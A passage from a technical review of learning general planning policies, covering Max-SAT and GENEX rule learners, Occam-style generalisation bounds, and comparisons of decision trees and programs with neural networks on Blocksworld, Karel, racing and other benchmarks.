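Σ w(f), summed over the selected features f,

where w(f) is the size of the expression that defines f. This is a weighted Max-SAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy some logical constraints and pays a price for breaking others. The rules come afterwards. Each good move becomes a rule that records which features were zero before the move and how they changed, and duplicates merge.

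The objective therefore penalizes complicated features but not the number of rules, although having few features limits how many different rules are possible.

It helps to let the solver choose the moves, because a planner's solutions may not fit any simple policy, even if one exists. Allowing paths up to twice the shortest length also helps, because many domains have compact general policies but no compact one that always takes the shortest path. In Blocksworld, for example, putting every block on the table and then building the towers in order never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves.

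Francès and colleagues learned policies with one to seven rules and two to five features in nine domains, using at most three small training instances for each. For a version of Blocksworld without a gripper, training with five blocks produced one rule with four alternative effects. The rule moves misplaced blocks to the table, and moves a block from the table to its final position once everything below that position is correct. The policy solved 100 test problems with 10 to 30 blocks, and Francès and colleagues proved that it solves every problem in this domain.

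The drawback is that the solver has to consider every state. Delivery required 38 million logical clauses and 51 minutes of computing, even on 4 × 4 grids. Larger instances or pools quickly become infeasible.

### Generalising from a single plan

In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner separate the two choices. A planner supplies the good moves, and an algorithm called GENEX selects the features. GENEX treats the selection as a *hitting set problem*, which asks for a cheap collection of items that includes at least one item from each of several sets. Here the items are features, and their cost is again the size of their definition. There are three kinds of set:

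- for each good move, the features that change during it;
- for each pair of a good and a bad move, the features that change differently in the two;
- for each pair of a goal state and another state in the plans, the features that are zero in one but not in the other.

The earlier five-move plan clears block A by lifting D, C and B in turn. Two features describe its states, H (the gripper is holding a block) and n (the number of blocks above A). H changes in every move, but it can't distinguish the end of the plan from the state after lifting D, since the gripper is holding a block in both. n can, because it is 0 at the end and 2 after lifting D, but it doesn't change when the gripper puts a block down. GENEX therefore needs both features, unless the pool contains others that could replace them. The five moves then reduce to the familiar "pick up" and "put away" rules, except that "put away"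 now also requires n > 0.

The Max-SAT learner needed a third feature for this task, "A is clear", because it also covered states that the plan never visits, where the gripper is holding A itself.

GENEX adds features greedily, choosing those that hit the most remaining sets relative to their weight, so it may not find the selection with the lowest total weight. Whenever it adds a feature, it also adds any others needed to show that the rules halt. Every policy it returns is therefore acyclic, but may still get stuck or reach a dead end.

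A second algorithm, WRAPPER, looks for these faults:

1. Ask a planner to solve every training instance. Start with the longest plan and treat its moves as good.
2. Run GENEX to get a policy, and try the policy on the instance that the plan came from.
3. If the policy has no move in some state, ask the planner for one and add it to the good moves. If the policy reaches a dead end, add the move that led there to the bad moves. In either case, return to step 2.
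4. Test the policy on all the training instances. If it fails on any, start again with another plan or, if single plans don't work, with several plans together.

WRAPPER resembles DAgger, which also runs the student policy and queries a teacher about the states it reaches. But WRAPPER queries the planner only when the policy gets stuck or fails, so the policy can act differently from the planner everywhere else.

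Bonet and Geffner tried the method on 34 domains, with pools of up to about 260,000 features, compared with at most about 2,000 for earlier learners of this type. The method found policies that solved all the training instances in 20 domains, and in 14 of these it generalised from a single plan. In five of the 14, the first plan was enough without any additions.

Of the 14 failures, three were timeouts after 12 hours. In the other 11, the plans contained a move that changed no feature in the pool, so no rule could describe the move as progress. Failures of this kind at least show which move the feature language can't describe. Bonet and Geffner believe longer feature definitions would rarely help, because most of these domains need features beyond two-variable logic. For example, the method solved versions of Logistics with one truck or one package but failed on the full version.

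### Tests on larger instances

Solving the training instances doesn't show that a policy is general. In Sokoban, Bonet and Geffner obtained a policy that solved eight levels on a 7 × 7 grid, each with one stone to push. Finding it took nearly eight hours and 309 runs of GENEX. The policy has 50 rules and 15 features, and they describe it as highly overfitted. It has more than one rule for every two of the 94 good moves it is based on, so it compresses its examples very little.

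They tested 14 of the other policies on much larger instances. If a policy had no suitable move in a state, they treated its rules as a sketch and used a limited search to find a state that satisfied one of the rules. The last column shows where this happened.

| Domain | Good moves | Features | Rules | Larger instances solved | Needed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a block | 7 | 2 | 2 | 100% | no |
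| Gripper | 19 | 3 | 4 | 100% | no |
| Ferry | 17 | 4 | 5 | 100% | no |
| Childsnack | 15 | 6 | 8 | 41.7% | yes |
| Logistics, one package | 56 | 7 | 16 | 100% | no |
| Zenotravel, one plane | 122 | 7 | 18 | 100% | no |
| Blocksworld | 81 | 7 | 24 | 100% | yes |
| Sokoban, one stone | 94 | 15 | 50 | – | – |

Ten of the 14 policies solved every larger instance without search. The Blocksworld policy was trained on five instances with ten blocks and solved all 30 test instances, which had 20 to 45 blocks, but only with occasional use of search. The same was true of two policies for sliding-tile puzzles, which needed search on some boards larger than the 3 × 3 training boards.

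Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, was the only domain where coverage fell below 100%. Its policy has eight rules, fewer than the policies for Logistics and Zenotravel, which reached full coverage. The number of rules alone therefore doesn't predict which policies will generalise, though comparing different domains is a crude test because some need more rules than others.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

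*Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (Hofmann and Geffner, 2024) extended the Max-SAT approach to actions with several possible outcomes of unknown probability. A policy solves a problem with such actions if it eventually reaches the goal, assuming that every possible outcome of a repeated action eventually occurs.

Hofmann and Geffner first assume that the agent can choose the outcome of each action, which gives an ordinary planning problem. Rules that solve this easier problem may be unsafe, because they depend on favorable outcomes. They therefore also learn *constraints*, which describe dead ends. The policy may take an action only if at least one of its outcomes fits a rule and none matches a constraint.

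In their Acrobatics domain, an acrobat must reach the far end of a beam, and the only ladder is at the near end. The learned policy is:

- On the beam, get closer to the far end.
- On the ground, climb up if possible, and otherwise move towards the ladder.
- Constraint: never risk being on the ground with a broken leg.

Jumping would move the acrobat closer more quickly, but it can end in a fall and a broken leg, so the constraint forbids it. Walking can also end in a fall, but the acrobat can then return to the ladder and try again.

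The learned policies solved all the test instances in seven of 12 domains. When Hofmann and Geffner used constraints on moves instead of states, the number rose to nine. The domains include beam walking, where Messa and Pereira's compression had not made the policy any smaller. A policy with only two features covers beams of every length tested. The failures occurred mainly because the optimisation problem was too large for the solver or for 220 GB of memory.

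Hofmann and Geffner proved that three of the policies are correct in general, but a correct policy can still be hard to read. In the Islands domain, a person must cross a bridge that monkeys may be blocking. The rules never mention monkeys. At the bridge, they require the person either to cross or to take an action that changes none of the features, and moving a monkey is the only such action. If the domain gained an action such as "wait", the same rules would allow the person to wait forever. Readers therefore need to know which actions exist to understand the rules.

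### Looking several moves ahead

Recent work avoids some of the limits on features by combining a policy with a short search. Aichmüller and colleagues build on Aichmüller and Geffner's neural networks, which choose among the states a search can reach, so the result isn't a set of readable rules.

The search builds on IW(1), which keeps a state only if some fact is true for the first time. In Blocksworld with 488 blocks, there are about 238,000 facts of the form "x is on y" alone, so even this search is slow. *Abstracted* IW(1) replaces all but one of the objects in a fact with their types. "B is on C" becomes "B is on some block" and "some block is on C", which leaves fewer than 1,000 abstracted facts of this form. Facts in the goal keep their object names. With this abstraction, the search is no longer guaranteed to solve problems of width 1, but its computation grows only in proportion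 to the number of objects.

Aichmüller and colleagues also changed the network's input to describe the current state once and list only what would differ in each of the other states the search found. Earlier versions processed a full description of every state. The new input lets the network compare all the states in a single pass. Training that needed more than 24 GB of graphics memory now fits in 4 GB.

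They tested the method on 900 problems from a 2023 planning competition:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Old encoding, IW(1) | 463 |
| Old encoding, abstracted IW(1) | 457 |
| New encoding, IW(1) | 529 |
| New encoding, abstracted IW(1) | 668 |
| Network that chooses single actions | 519 |
| LAMA, a planner that searches each problem from scratch | 586 |

The abstraction helped only with the new encoding. The two together solved all 90 Blocksworld problems, which have up to 488 blocks, after training on at most 20. The totals may slightly overstate performance, because the researchers tested five versions of each trained network and reported the best result.

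The search also reduces what the network has to represent. Rovers and Satellite both need features that two-variable logic cannot express. The network that chooses single actions solved 27 of the 90 Rovers problems and 51 of the 90 Satellite problems, while the full method solved 67 and 88. GENEX failed in Rovers because it lacked the necessary features, and in Satellite because it timed out. Sketches similarly reduce what readable rules have to represent.

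Lookahead didn't help in every domain. The full method solved 13 of 90 Sokoban problems, while LAMA solved 44. In Floortile, where one wrong move can make the goal unreachable, the full method solved none and LAMA solved 15.

### Faithfulness without a teacher

Extraction methods such as VIPER start from a trained policy and usually a simulator. Methods that learn from plans need a description of the domain, a planner that can solve small instances, and a language for conditions or features. The Max-SAT methods use a complete list of states and moves instead of a planner.

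A trained policy used as a teacher can provide an action for any state, and a deterministic policy always provides the same action for the same state. A planner solves each problem separately and may make the same kind of choice differently each time, as with the shortcuts in Forest. Rules that copied all of the planner's choices would have to account for these arbitrary differences.

Agreement with the examples is therefore a weak standard for rules learned from plans. GENEX guarantees that its policies permit every good move and no bad one in the examples, and the overfitted Sokoban policy meets this standard as fully as the two rules for clearing a block do. A more useful test is whether the rules solve every instance in the intended class. This can be stricter than testing faithfulness, because a student can copy a faulty teacher perfectly and still fail to reach the goal.

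Value loss still has a natural equivalent, which compares the policy with the shortest solution instead of the teacher's performance. On the 25-block problems it solved, Martín and Geffner's first policy took 71.1 steps on average, about 3% more than the optimal 68.9.

The two approaches could also be combined. GENEX doesn't require its good moves to come from a planner, so a trained network could supply them. The resulting rules would permit every recorded move and would always halt. But if the network's recorded moves contained a loop, GENEX would find no policy, because a policy that permits every move in a loop might never halt.

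## Why would a shorter policy generalise better?

There are fewer short policies than long ones, so a short policy that solves many training instances is less likely to have done so by luck. This is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Learning theory turns it into a guarantee with four premises:

1. Researchers fix a language for rules before they see the training instances, and the learned rule set takes b bits in that language.
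2. The training instances are independent random draws from one distribution.
3. The rule set solves all m of them.
4. New instances come from the same distribution.

### From bits to instances

Call a rule set *bad* if it fails on more than a share ε of instances. A bad rule set solves one random instance with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent ones with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are only 2^b strings of b bits, so the chance that any bad rule set solves all m instances is at most 2^b · e^(−εm). This is no larger than δ if

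m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many training instances, the probability is at least 1 − δ that any b-bit rule set that solves them all will fail on at most a fraction ε of new ones. Rivest gives the same proof for any finite class of functions, with the logarithm of the number of functions in place of b ln 2.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a rule set of 200 bits needs about 2,865 instances, and one of a million bits needs about 13.9 million. With 30 yes/no features and at most two conditions per rule, there are 1,801 possible tests. If there are two possible actions, each rule takes about 11.8 bits, so 200 bits can hold 16 rules. A table listing an action for every combination of the same features needs about a billion bits.

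A rule set that merely stores its examples has no guarantee of generalising. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter in Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, shows that storing examples in a table takes n + 1 bits per example with n features. The description length b then grows at least as fast as the number of examples m, so adding examples never produces a guarantee. The chapter proves that weaker compression is enough, as long as b grows in proportion to m^β with β below 1. But the number of examples needed rises steeply as β approaches 1, because the formula contains the exponent 1/(1 − β), which is 2 for β = 0.5 and 10 for β = 0.9. The overfitted Sokoban policy, with 50 rules for 94 good moves, is close to uncompressed.

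### Decision lists and whole runs

A guarantee for rules that fit the examples is useful only if a program can find such rules. Rivest proved that a program can do this efficiently for decision lists with at most k conditions per rule. Both the number of examples needed and the computing time grow only polynomially with the number of features. His greedy algorithm, which Khardon later adapted, accepts only rules that are right about every remaining example they match. It never needs to backtrack, because a list that fits all the examples also fits those that remain after each step.

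Finding the shortest list is NP-hard. The algorithm doesn't attempt it, since the guarantee covers every list in the class that fits the examples. However, allowing lists of any length makes the class larger. With 30 features and two conditions per rule, identifying one list takes up to about 19,700 bits, which raises the requirement from 2,865 examples to about 274,000.

Rivest's examples are separate questions with correct answers, whereas a policy's actions determine which states come next. *Learning to Take Actions* (Khardon, 1999) extends the guarantee to policies. If a learner finds a policy, from a class of |H| policies, that agrees with a teacher at every step of (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ) independent runs by the teacher, then with confidence 1 − δ that policy's probability of success is at most ε below the teacher's.

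The counting argument shows that the student probably agrees with the teacher at every step in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the teacher's runs. Both policies are deterministic, so a run on which they agree is equally likely under either, and the student succeeds on those runs whenever the teacher does. The bound doesn't depend on the length of a run because a run with any wrong action counts as one error. The bounds from Ross and colleagues depend on length because they count errors per state.

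Perfect agreement is a demanding condition. In Khardon's Blocksworld experiment, no list in the class fitted the planner's solutions, so the guarantee didn't apply.

Khardon also points out that rules with variables can be learned from fewer examples than rules about named objects. There are nine ways to fill in "… is on …" with three variables, but 400 ways with the names of 20 blocks. Adding more blocks increases only the second number.

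### Larger instances

The guarantee covers only new instances from the training distribution. If every training instance has at most five blocks, a policy can meet the bound and still fail on every instance with six. In practice, performance can decline more gradually. Khardon's lists, learned from instances with eight blocks, solved 79% of instances of that size but, as Martín and Geffner report, only 48% of those with 20. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) treats such a shift in distribution as a threat to any such guarantee.

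We could add larger instances to the training distribution, but the bound limits only the overall failure rate, so it guarantees little about rare instances. Suppose 1% of instances have more than 100 blocks. With ε = 0.05, the policy may fail on all of them. To ensure that it solves at least half, we need ε = 0.005, which raises the number of training instances required for a 200-bit policy to about 28,600. The bound still doesn't cover sizes that never occur in the distribution.

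The limits on what the rules can express explain generalisation better than their length in bits does. The rules for clearing a block, for example, cannot treat tall towers differently from short ones. Researchers can also prove, without measuring a policy's length, that it works on problems of every size. Structural termination is one part of that proof.

The bound also can't explain some of the best results on larger instances, because the learners had too few examples. Bonet and Geffner's method often generalised from a single plan, but for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the formula requires 93 instances even when b = 0, meaning the class contains only one rule set.

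### Length depends on the language

Khardon gives a Blocksworld strategy with four rules for choosing actions. These rules use the conditions "in place" and "above", which take another four rules to define, so counting only the action rules would leave out half of the strategy.

The length also depends on what the language has to describe. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) report in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* that a general value function for Blocksworld seems to need a feature built with 49 grammar rules, and one for Logistics needs 22. The features for a policy can be much simpler.

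The natural remedy is to count the definitions as part of the length. Switching languages then adds a fixed number of bits, enough to define the old vocabulary in the new one. If the definitions take 100 bits, about 1,390 more instances are required at ε = 0.05. That increase is minor for a long policy but not for a short one. Francès and colleagues take this approach by minimising the total complexity of the features, though the result still depends on the grammar they chose.

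Researchers must also choose the language before seeing the data. Sterkenburg discusses a trick in which someone picks a complicated rule that fits the data perfectly, then defines a class containing only that rule, so that specifying it appears to take no bits. The guarantee doesn't apply here, because it limits the chance that random data will mislead us about a class we have already chosen, and this class was chosen using the data. The same problem arises when researchers invent a feature after studying the training instances, unless they test it on fresh ones.

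Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, accept that simplicity depends on the language and argue that learnability does too. Rivest mentions a class of logical formulas that no efficient algorithm can learn under standard assumptions, although a larger class that contains it is learnable. The larger class contains more formulas that fit the data, so finding one is easier.

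### Small classes of unreadable rules

The only fact the proof uses about the candidate rule sets is how many there are. Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd class. It contains only the rules whose position in an ordered list of all possible rules is p^(p^p), where p is a prime number no larger than the number of examples. The third rule is number 5^3125 in the list, so its description takes about 7,300 bits, and the fourth rule's description takes about 2.3 million.

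With 1,000 examples, the class has 168 members, one for each prime up to 1,000. If one of them fits all the examples, with 99% confidence it is wrong on at most about 1% of new cases. This is a stronger guarantee than a readable 200-bit rule set would get from the same data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

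However, a class is useful only if it contains a rule that works, and there is no reason to expect one among 168 arbitrary programs. Keinath-Esmail and Louis argue that the practical advantage of short descriptions is that they help a learner find a useful class. A learner that knows nothing about the right policy can start with the shortest rules and raise the length limit until one fits, but it can't start with the longest because there is no longest rule. If the language can express a working policy, the search will eventually include it.

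The learner doesn't need to know the right length in advance. It can divide the permitted risk δ among the possible lengths, giving length b the share δ/(b(b + 1)), so that the shares add up to δ. For a 200-bit rule set, this adds only about 212 instances to the original 2,865. Sterkenburg analyses a general version of this method, which trades fit to the data against the complexity of the class. He thinks it provides a real justification for preferring simplicity, since anyone who wants the guarantee has to accept such a trade-off. But the theory can't determine which rules count as simple. Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard the preference for simplicity as merely practical.

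A shorter policy that generalises better is not necessarily easier to read, because a 200-bit program can be baffling and a long list of similar rules can be easy to follow.

### Networks without a short description

Ståhlberg and colleagues trained a graph neural network to assign a value to each state, and their agent always moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest value. After training on Blocksworld problems with four to seven blocks, it solved all 20 test problems, with 9 to 17 blocks. No one has written this policy as a short list of rules. Counting the bits in the weights doesn't help either, because even 31,250 weights take up a million bits at the usual 32 bits each, and for a million bits the bound requires 13.9 million instances.

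This doesn't contradict the bound, which shows that a short description is enough for a guarantee but not that it is necessary. The network may also compute a simple function with complicated weights. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite evidence that deep networks are strongly biased towards functions with short descriptions. How far this bias explains their success is unsettled. Sterkenburg (2023) acknowledges that standard learning theory seems unable to explain how deep networks generalise.

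The network's design also helps explain why its policy generalises. It applies the same weights to every object, so, like a rule with variables, it can't treat block 7 as a special case. But the network has only 30 rounds of messages, so Ståhlberg and colleagues warn that it may fail to clear a block with many more than 30 blocks above it.

Extra vocabulary helps networks as well as rules. In Logistics, the network solved 17 of 28 test problems at first, and all 28 after the researchers added facts that combine existing relations, such as the location of a package that is inside a vehicle.

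### Optimal or general

Sometimes no short policy is both optimal and general. Finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard, even though such a plan has at most about two moves per block. If a policy with quickly computable rules were optimal in every instance, an agent could find a shortest plan in polynomial time by following it. This would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The simple strategy of first putting every block on the table is general, but it may waste moves.

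The rules must be quick to compute. "Find a shortest plan and take its first step" is a very short policy that is optimal in every domain, but choosing each action requires a search, and the policy's length in bits doesn't measure that computation.

Ståhlberg and colleagues tested the conflict by training the same type of network with two objectives. The first requires the value V(s) to equal 1 plus the lowest value among the neighbouring states, so V must be the exact distance to the goal. The second requires only that V(s) be at least that large and at most twice the true distance. The agent could not revisit states in these tests.

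| Domain | Test problems | Solved with exact distances | Solved with the looser objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Logistics | 28 | 1 | 17 |
| Delivery | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Reward (collecting rewards in a grid) | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| All eight domains | 269 | 199 | 243 |

In Blocksworld, the policies that were allowed to be suboptimal took only slightly more steps than necessary, with a total of 440 against a minimum of 422 on the 13 problems that an optimal planner could also solve. The conflict doesn't always have visible effects. Optimal planning is also NP-hard in Miconic, but both networks solved all 120 problems there when the agent couldn't revisit states. When the agent could revisit them, the network trained with the exact objective solved 108 problems, while the one trained with the looser objective still solved all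 120.

Requiring optimal moves can therefore exclude the short policies from a rule learner's search. The remaining policies need extra rules for cases where a simple strategy wastes moves, and those rules may not carry over to larger instances. Francès and colleagues allow plans of up to twice the minimum length for this reason.

### What the domain must supply

Suppose the table in Blocksworld has room for only ten blocks. The strategy "put every block on the table, then build the towers" still solves every instance with up to ten blocks, but it gets stuck with eleven. Its description is as short as before, so its length can't reveal this failure, which depends on the size of the table.

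The two rules for clearing a block generalise for similar reasons. They depend only on whether the gripper is holding a block and whether any blocks remain above the target. An instance with three blocks already contains all four combinations of these conditions, and taller towers add no new ones. The rules still work on them because lifting the top block has the same effect however many blocks are underneath.

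If a short policy solves many random instances, its brevity makes luck an unlikely explanation, and it should solve most others of the same kind. Success on larger instances also requires a domain in which the same situations recur at every size, and a language that can describe them. When both conditions hold, a short policy that works at every size can exist, and searching for short rules is a good way to find it.

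## How well do extracted trees and programs transfer, compared with neural networks?

The one-test tree extracted from the smallest chain of blocks was optimal for every longer chain. Azeem and colleagues applied the same method, 1–2–3–Go!, to 21 families of problems, mostly from a standard set of verification benchmarks. The instances in a family differ in one numerical parameter, such as the number of processes in a protocol or a time limit.

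### From small models to huge ones

As with the chain, Azeem and colleagues fitted each tree to the optimal actions from one or two small instances, then ran it on larger ones. They pooled the examples from the small instances and, when examples for the same state disagreed, used the most common action.

Action names need to keep their meaning as the instance grows. In the dining philosophers problem, philosophers around a table compete for the forks between them. If a model numbers its actions from 0, action 3 makes the first philosopher eat when there are three philosophers, but makes the fourth one think when there are four or more. Azeem and colleagues therefore label each action with the process it belongs to and the line of the model that defines it.

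Once a tree has fixed every choice, only chance remains, so calculating the result is much easier than finding the best policy. Trees could therefore be evaluated exactly on some models that Storm couldn't solve within an hour. Building a tree usually took less than five seconds.

The trees were near-optimal in 13 of the 21 families, by their count. One tree came from a model of the FireWire protocol with a delay of 3, where the aim is to make a particular outcome as unlikely as possible. With a delay of 34, both the tree and the best policy prevent that outcome, while random choices always lead to it.

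Some of the 13 successes are weak evidence of transfer, because in at least six of them, picking an available action at random at every step scores about the same as the tree. With 34 philosophers, for example, both reach the goal with certainty. "Near-optimal" also refers to absolute differences, so relative differences can be large. In one family, the probability of an unwanted outcome was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴³ under the tree, while the minimum was 5.0 × 10⁻²⁰⁷.

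In several of the failures, the tree lacked information that the larger instances required. CSMA is a protocol for stations that share a communication line, and in one of its families the goal is to maximize the probability that every station gets its message through. Azeem and colleagues fitted the tree to models with two and three stations, so its tests can't refer to a fourth or fifth station. With five stations, the tree succeeds with probability 0.05, compared with an optimum of 0.70. Even policies that fix an arbitrary action for each state do better on average, at 0.24.

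Part of this loss appears even on an instance the tree was trained on. With three stations, it achieves only 0.52 against an optimum of 0.86. This may be because the training examples for two and three stations were pooled, since a test that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

Ignoring the extra stations does no harm if the property doesn't depend on them. In another CSMA family, the scheduler's goal is to minimize the probability that at least one station gets its message through. With eight stations, the minimum is 0.04. The tree achieves about 0.03 in simulations with an error margin of 0.05, while random choices give about 0.75.

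In the Mars rover family, the missing information is a number x that sets the probabilities of random events. The tree can test the state but not x. Its policy comes from a model with x = 0.01 and succeeds with probability 0.20 whatever x is. The optimal success probability is also 0.20 at x = 0.01, but it rises to 0.36 at x = 0.55 and 0.67 at x = 0.89. Letting the tree test x and training it on several values of x might solve this problem.

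In the Pac-Man family, the goal is to minimize the probability of a crash within a time limit. The tree was learned from a model with a five-step limit, which contains no examples of how to stay safe for longer. With a limit of 25 steps, the tree's policy crashes with probability 0.87, compared with an optimum of 0.55. With 200 steps, it is almost certain to crash, although the optimum is still 0.55.

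Azeem and colleagues credit the successes to the form of the policy, an idea they call "generalizability by explainability". But they kept splitting each tree until no test could separate the remaining examples, with no penalty for size, and they didn't compare full trees with pruned ones. The experiment therefore shows that trees can transfer, but not that shorter trees transfer better. They also chose their training instances after trying several sets on larger models, which may have made the results slightly too favourable.

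### The case for programs

The baselines for 1–2–3–Go! didn't include neural networks. Researchers who write policies as programs have compared them with neural networks, and the programs did better in early results.

Verma and colleagues used NDPS to find racing programs that finished every track not used in training, while the neural networks crashed on all of them. They suggested that the sketch, which limits the allowed programs, also prevents overfitting. In later work on PROPEL, they again reported that programs transferred better.

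Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced LEAPS, which writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. LEAPS first trains a network to turn programs into lists of numbers and back, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar lists. It then searches for a list that decodes into a successful program. Some of the programs it found on small grids worked equally well on 100 × 100 grids, where neural network policies mostly failed.

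Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) reported that learned state machines generalised better than neural networks to tighter parking spaces. The parking policy they learned alternates between "forward and left" and "back and right". Their method uses a teacher to find action sequences that succeed and stay close to what the current state machine would do, then fits a new state machine to those sequences.

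Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the neural-network experiments from these comparisons. They suspected that the programs had transferred better partly because they received different inputs or were worse at maximising the reward, and that networks would transfer too without these differences.

### Racing: a more cautious objective

In the racing experiments, the reward at each moment was

β · V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

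where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. If the car points straight along the track, this equals (β − |d|)V. With the original β = 1, speeding up increases the reward as long as |d| is below 1. With β = 0.5, speeding up reduces the reward whenever |d| is above 0.5. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with β = 0.5, which makes fast driving pay only near the centre line.

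The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The percentages show how many of the cautious networks that had learned to finish the training track also finished each new track.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
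| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The networks' transfer improved even though they still received all 29 sensor readings, rather than the narrower input that the programs used. This supports the explanation that training on the original objective had made them drive too fast for sharper turns.

However, only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish G-Track-1 in training, and only 4 of 15 learned to finish Aalborg. Leaving out the rest is reasonable, because their failure is visible on the training track. But the 100% figures come from only four networks, and the NDPS results come from three runs per training track.

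Speed also doesn't fully explain the difference in transfer. On G-Track-1, the programs were faster than the cautious networks but still finished both new tracks in every run, so they may have had an advantage there. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would also crash on new tracks if they were better optimised for the training tracks, but didn't test this.

### Karel: fewer inputs and a simpler network

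Karel programs can only check the robot's immediate surroundings, for example whether the cell in front is clear. One of the original networks took the whole grid as input, and another took only the surroundings but was *recurrent*, meaning it carried memory from step to step. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network without memory the same narrow input as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action matters because the robot can see the same surroundings going up a staircase as going down.

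The table shows the average return on the small training grids, then on 100 × 100 grids. The highest possible return is 1.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Recurrent network, surroundings | Simple network, surroundings and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
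| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network transferred perfectly in four of the five tasks, two more than the LEAPS programs. Its limited input helps to explain this. The input consists of four yes/no sensors (front clear, left clear, right clear, marker present) and the robot's previous action, which is one of five. After the first move, the network can therefore distinguish at most 2⁴ × 5 = 80 situations, and a larger grid adds no new ones. In the maze, for example, it can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works at any size. Although the network has many weights, its policy would fit in a table with about 80 rows.

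These results support narrow input as the explanation, although it wasn't enough by itself, because the recurrent network also had it and often failed even on the small grids. Rajabpour and colleagues think recurrent networks are harder to train. They also took the older networks' results from the original paper instead of retraining them, so other differences in training may have contributed. In three of the tasks, they trained the simple network on every possible placement of the robot and the goal.

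Using programs also helps somewhat, because a programming language with only a few sensors automatically excludes irrelevant input that a network's designer would have to remove. But in both cases the benefit comes from someone's choice of sensors, and a network can be given the same ones.

### Parking and mazes: where networks still struggle

In the parking task, the gap between the two parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the tests. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 deep Q-networks and tested each on 100 starting positions from both ranges.

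| | State machines | Deep Q-networks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every training position | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved every test position | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in tests | 16% | 18% |

Neither kind of policy transfers reliably. The networks did much better in training and slightly better on average in the tests, but none of the six that mastered the training positions also mastered the tests. The two perfect state machines suggest that the right representation can transfer completely when the search finds it, but two cases are weak evidence that representation explains the transfer. The networks also learned from a reward that Rajabpour and colleagues had to design, because the original task had none suitable for reinforcement learning.

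They argue that these benchmarks understate the value of programs, because the tasks don't require anything that is hard for networks to learn. As an example of a better benchmark, they propose a *sparse maze*, whose corridors are two cells wide. The robot often has no wall beside it, so following the right-hand wall no longer works. A robot that senses only its surroundings would need to remember where it has been.

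FunSearch looks for a program by having a language model repeatedly write and revise code, keeping what scores well. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all the cells one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program scored 1.00 on both the 20 × 20 training mazes and the 100 × 100 test mazes. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on the training mazes and 0.11 on the test mazes.

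This comparison favours the program for reasons other than its form. The program reads the complete map of walls and the goal's position, and plans the whole route before moving, although Rajabpour and colleagues describe an agent that senses only nearby cells. They acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, which a robot exploring an unknown maze can't do. The language model's training data also almost certainly included the algorithm. The network failed on the small mazes too, so its low score on the large ones reflects a failure to learn the task rather than to transfer. The result shows that a short program with loops and a queue can work at every size, but it doesn't separate the effect of representation from that of input.

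### Newer comparisons

Benchmarks from 2026 cover a wider range of tasks but still don't isolate the effect of representation. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares programs and networks on 14 games with continuous movement, whose tasks include dodging cats, playing football and getting around obstacles. All the programs use the same small language. Each game generates its levels at random, so they differ in layout but not in kind.

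In their best method for finding programs, a coding agent writes a program with a gap, and a search tool tries every short expression that could fill it. The search took 20 minutes per game, while training the networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, took 140 minutes on average.

A policy's score in a game is its result on the worst of 5 to 50 levels. By this measure, the programs did better in ten games, the networks did better in three, and they tied in one. The table shows five of the games.

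| Game | Program, worst level | Network, worst level | Network, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinding | 8 | 2 | 7.6 |
| MouseCats | 1,572 | 595 | 3,031.4 |
| Dodgeball | 9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Chase | 8 | 35 | 62.0 |
| ButtonCats | 24 | 157 | 172.0 |

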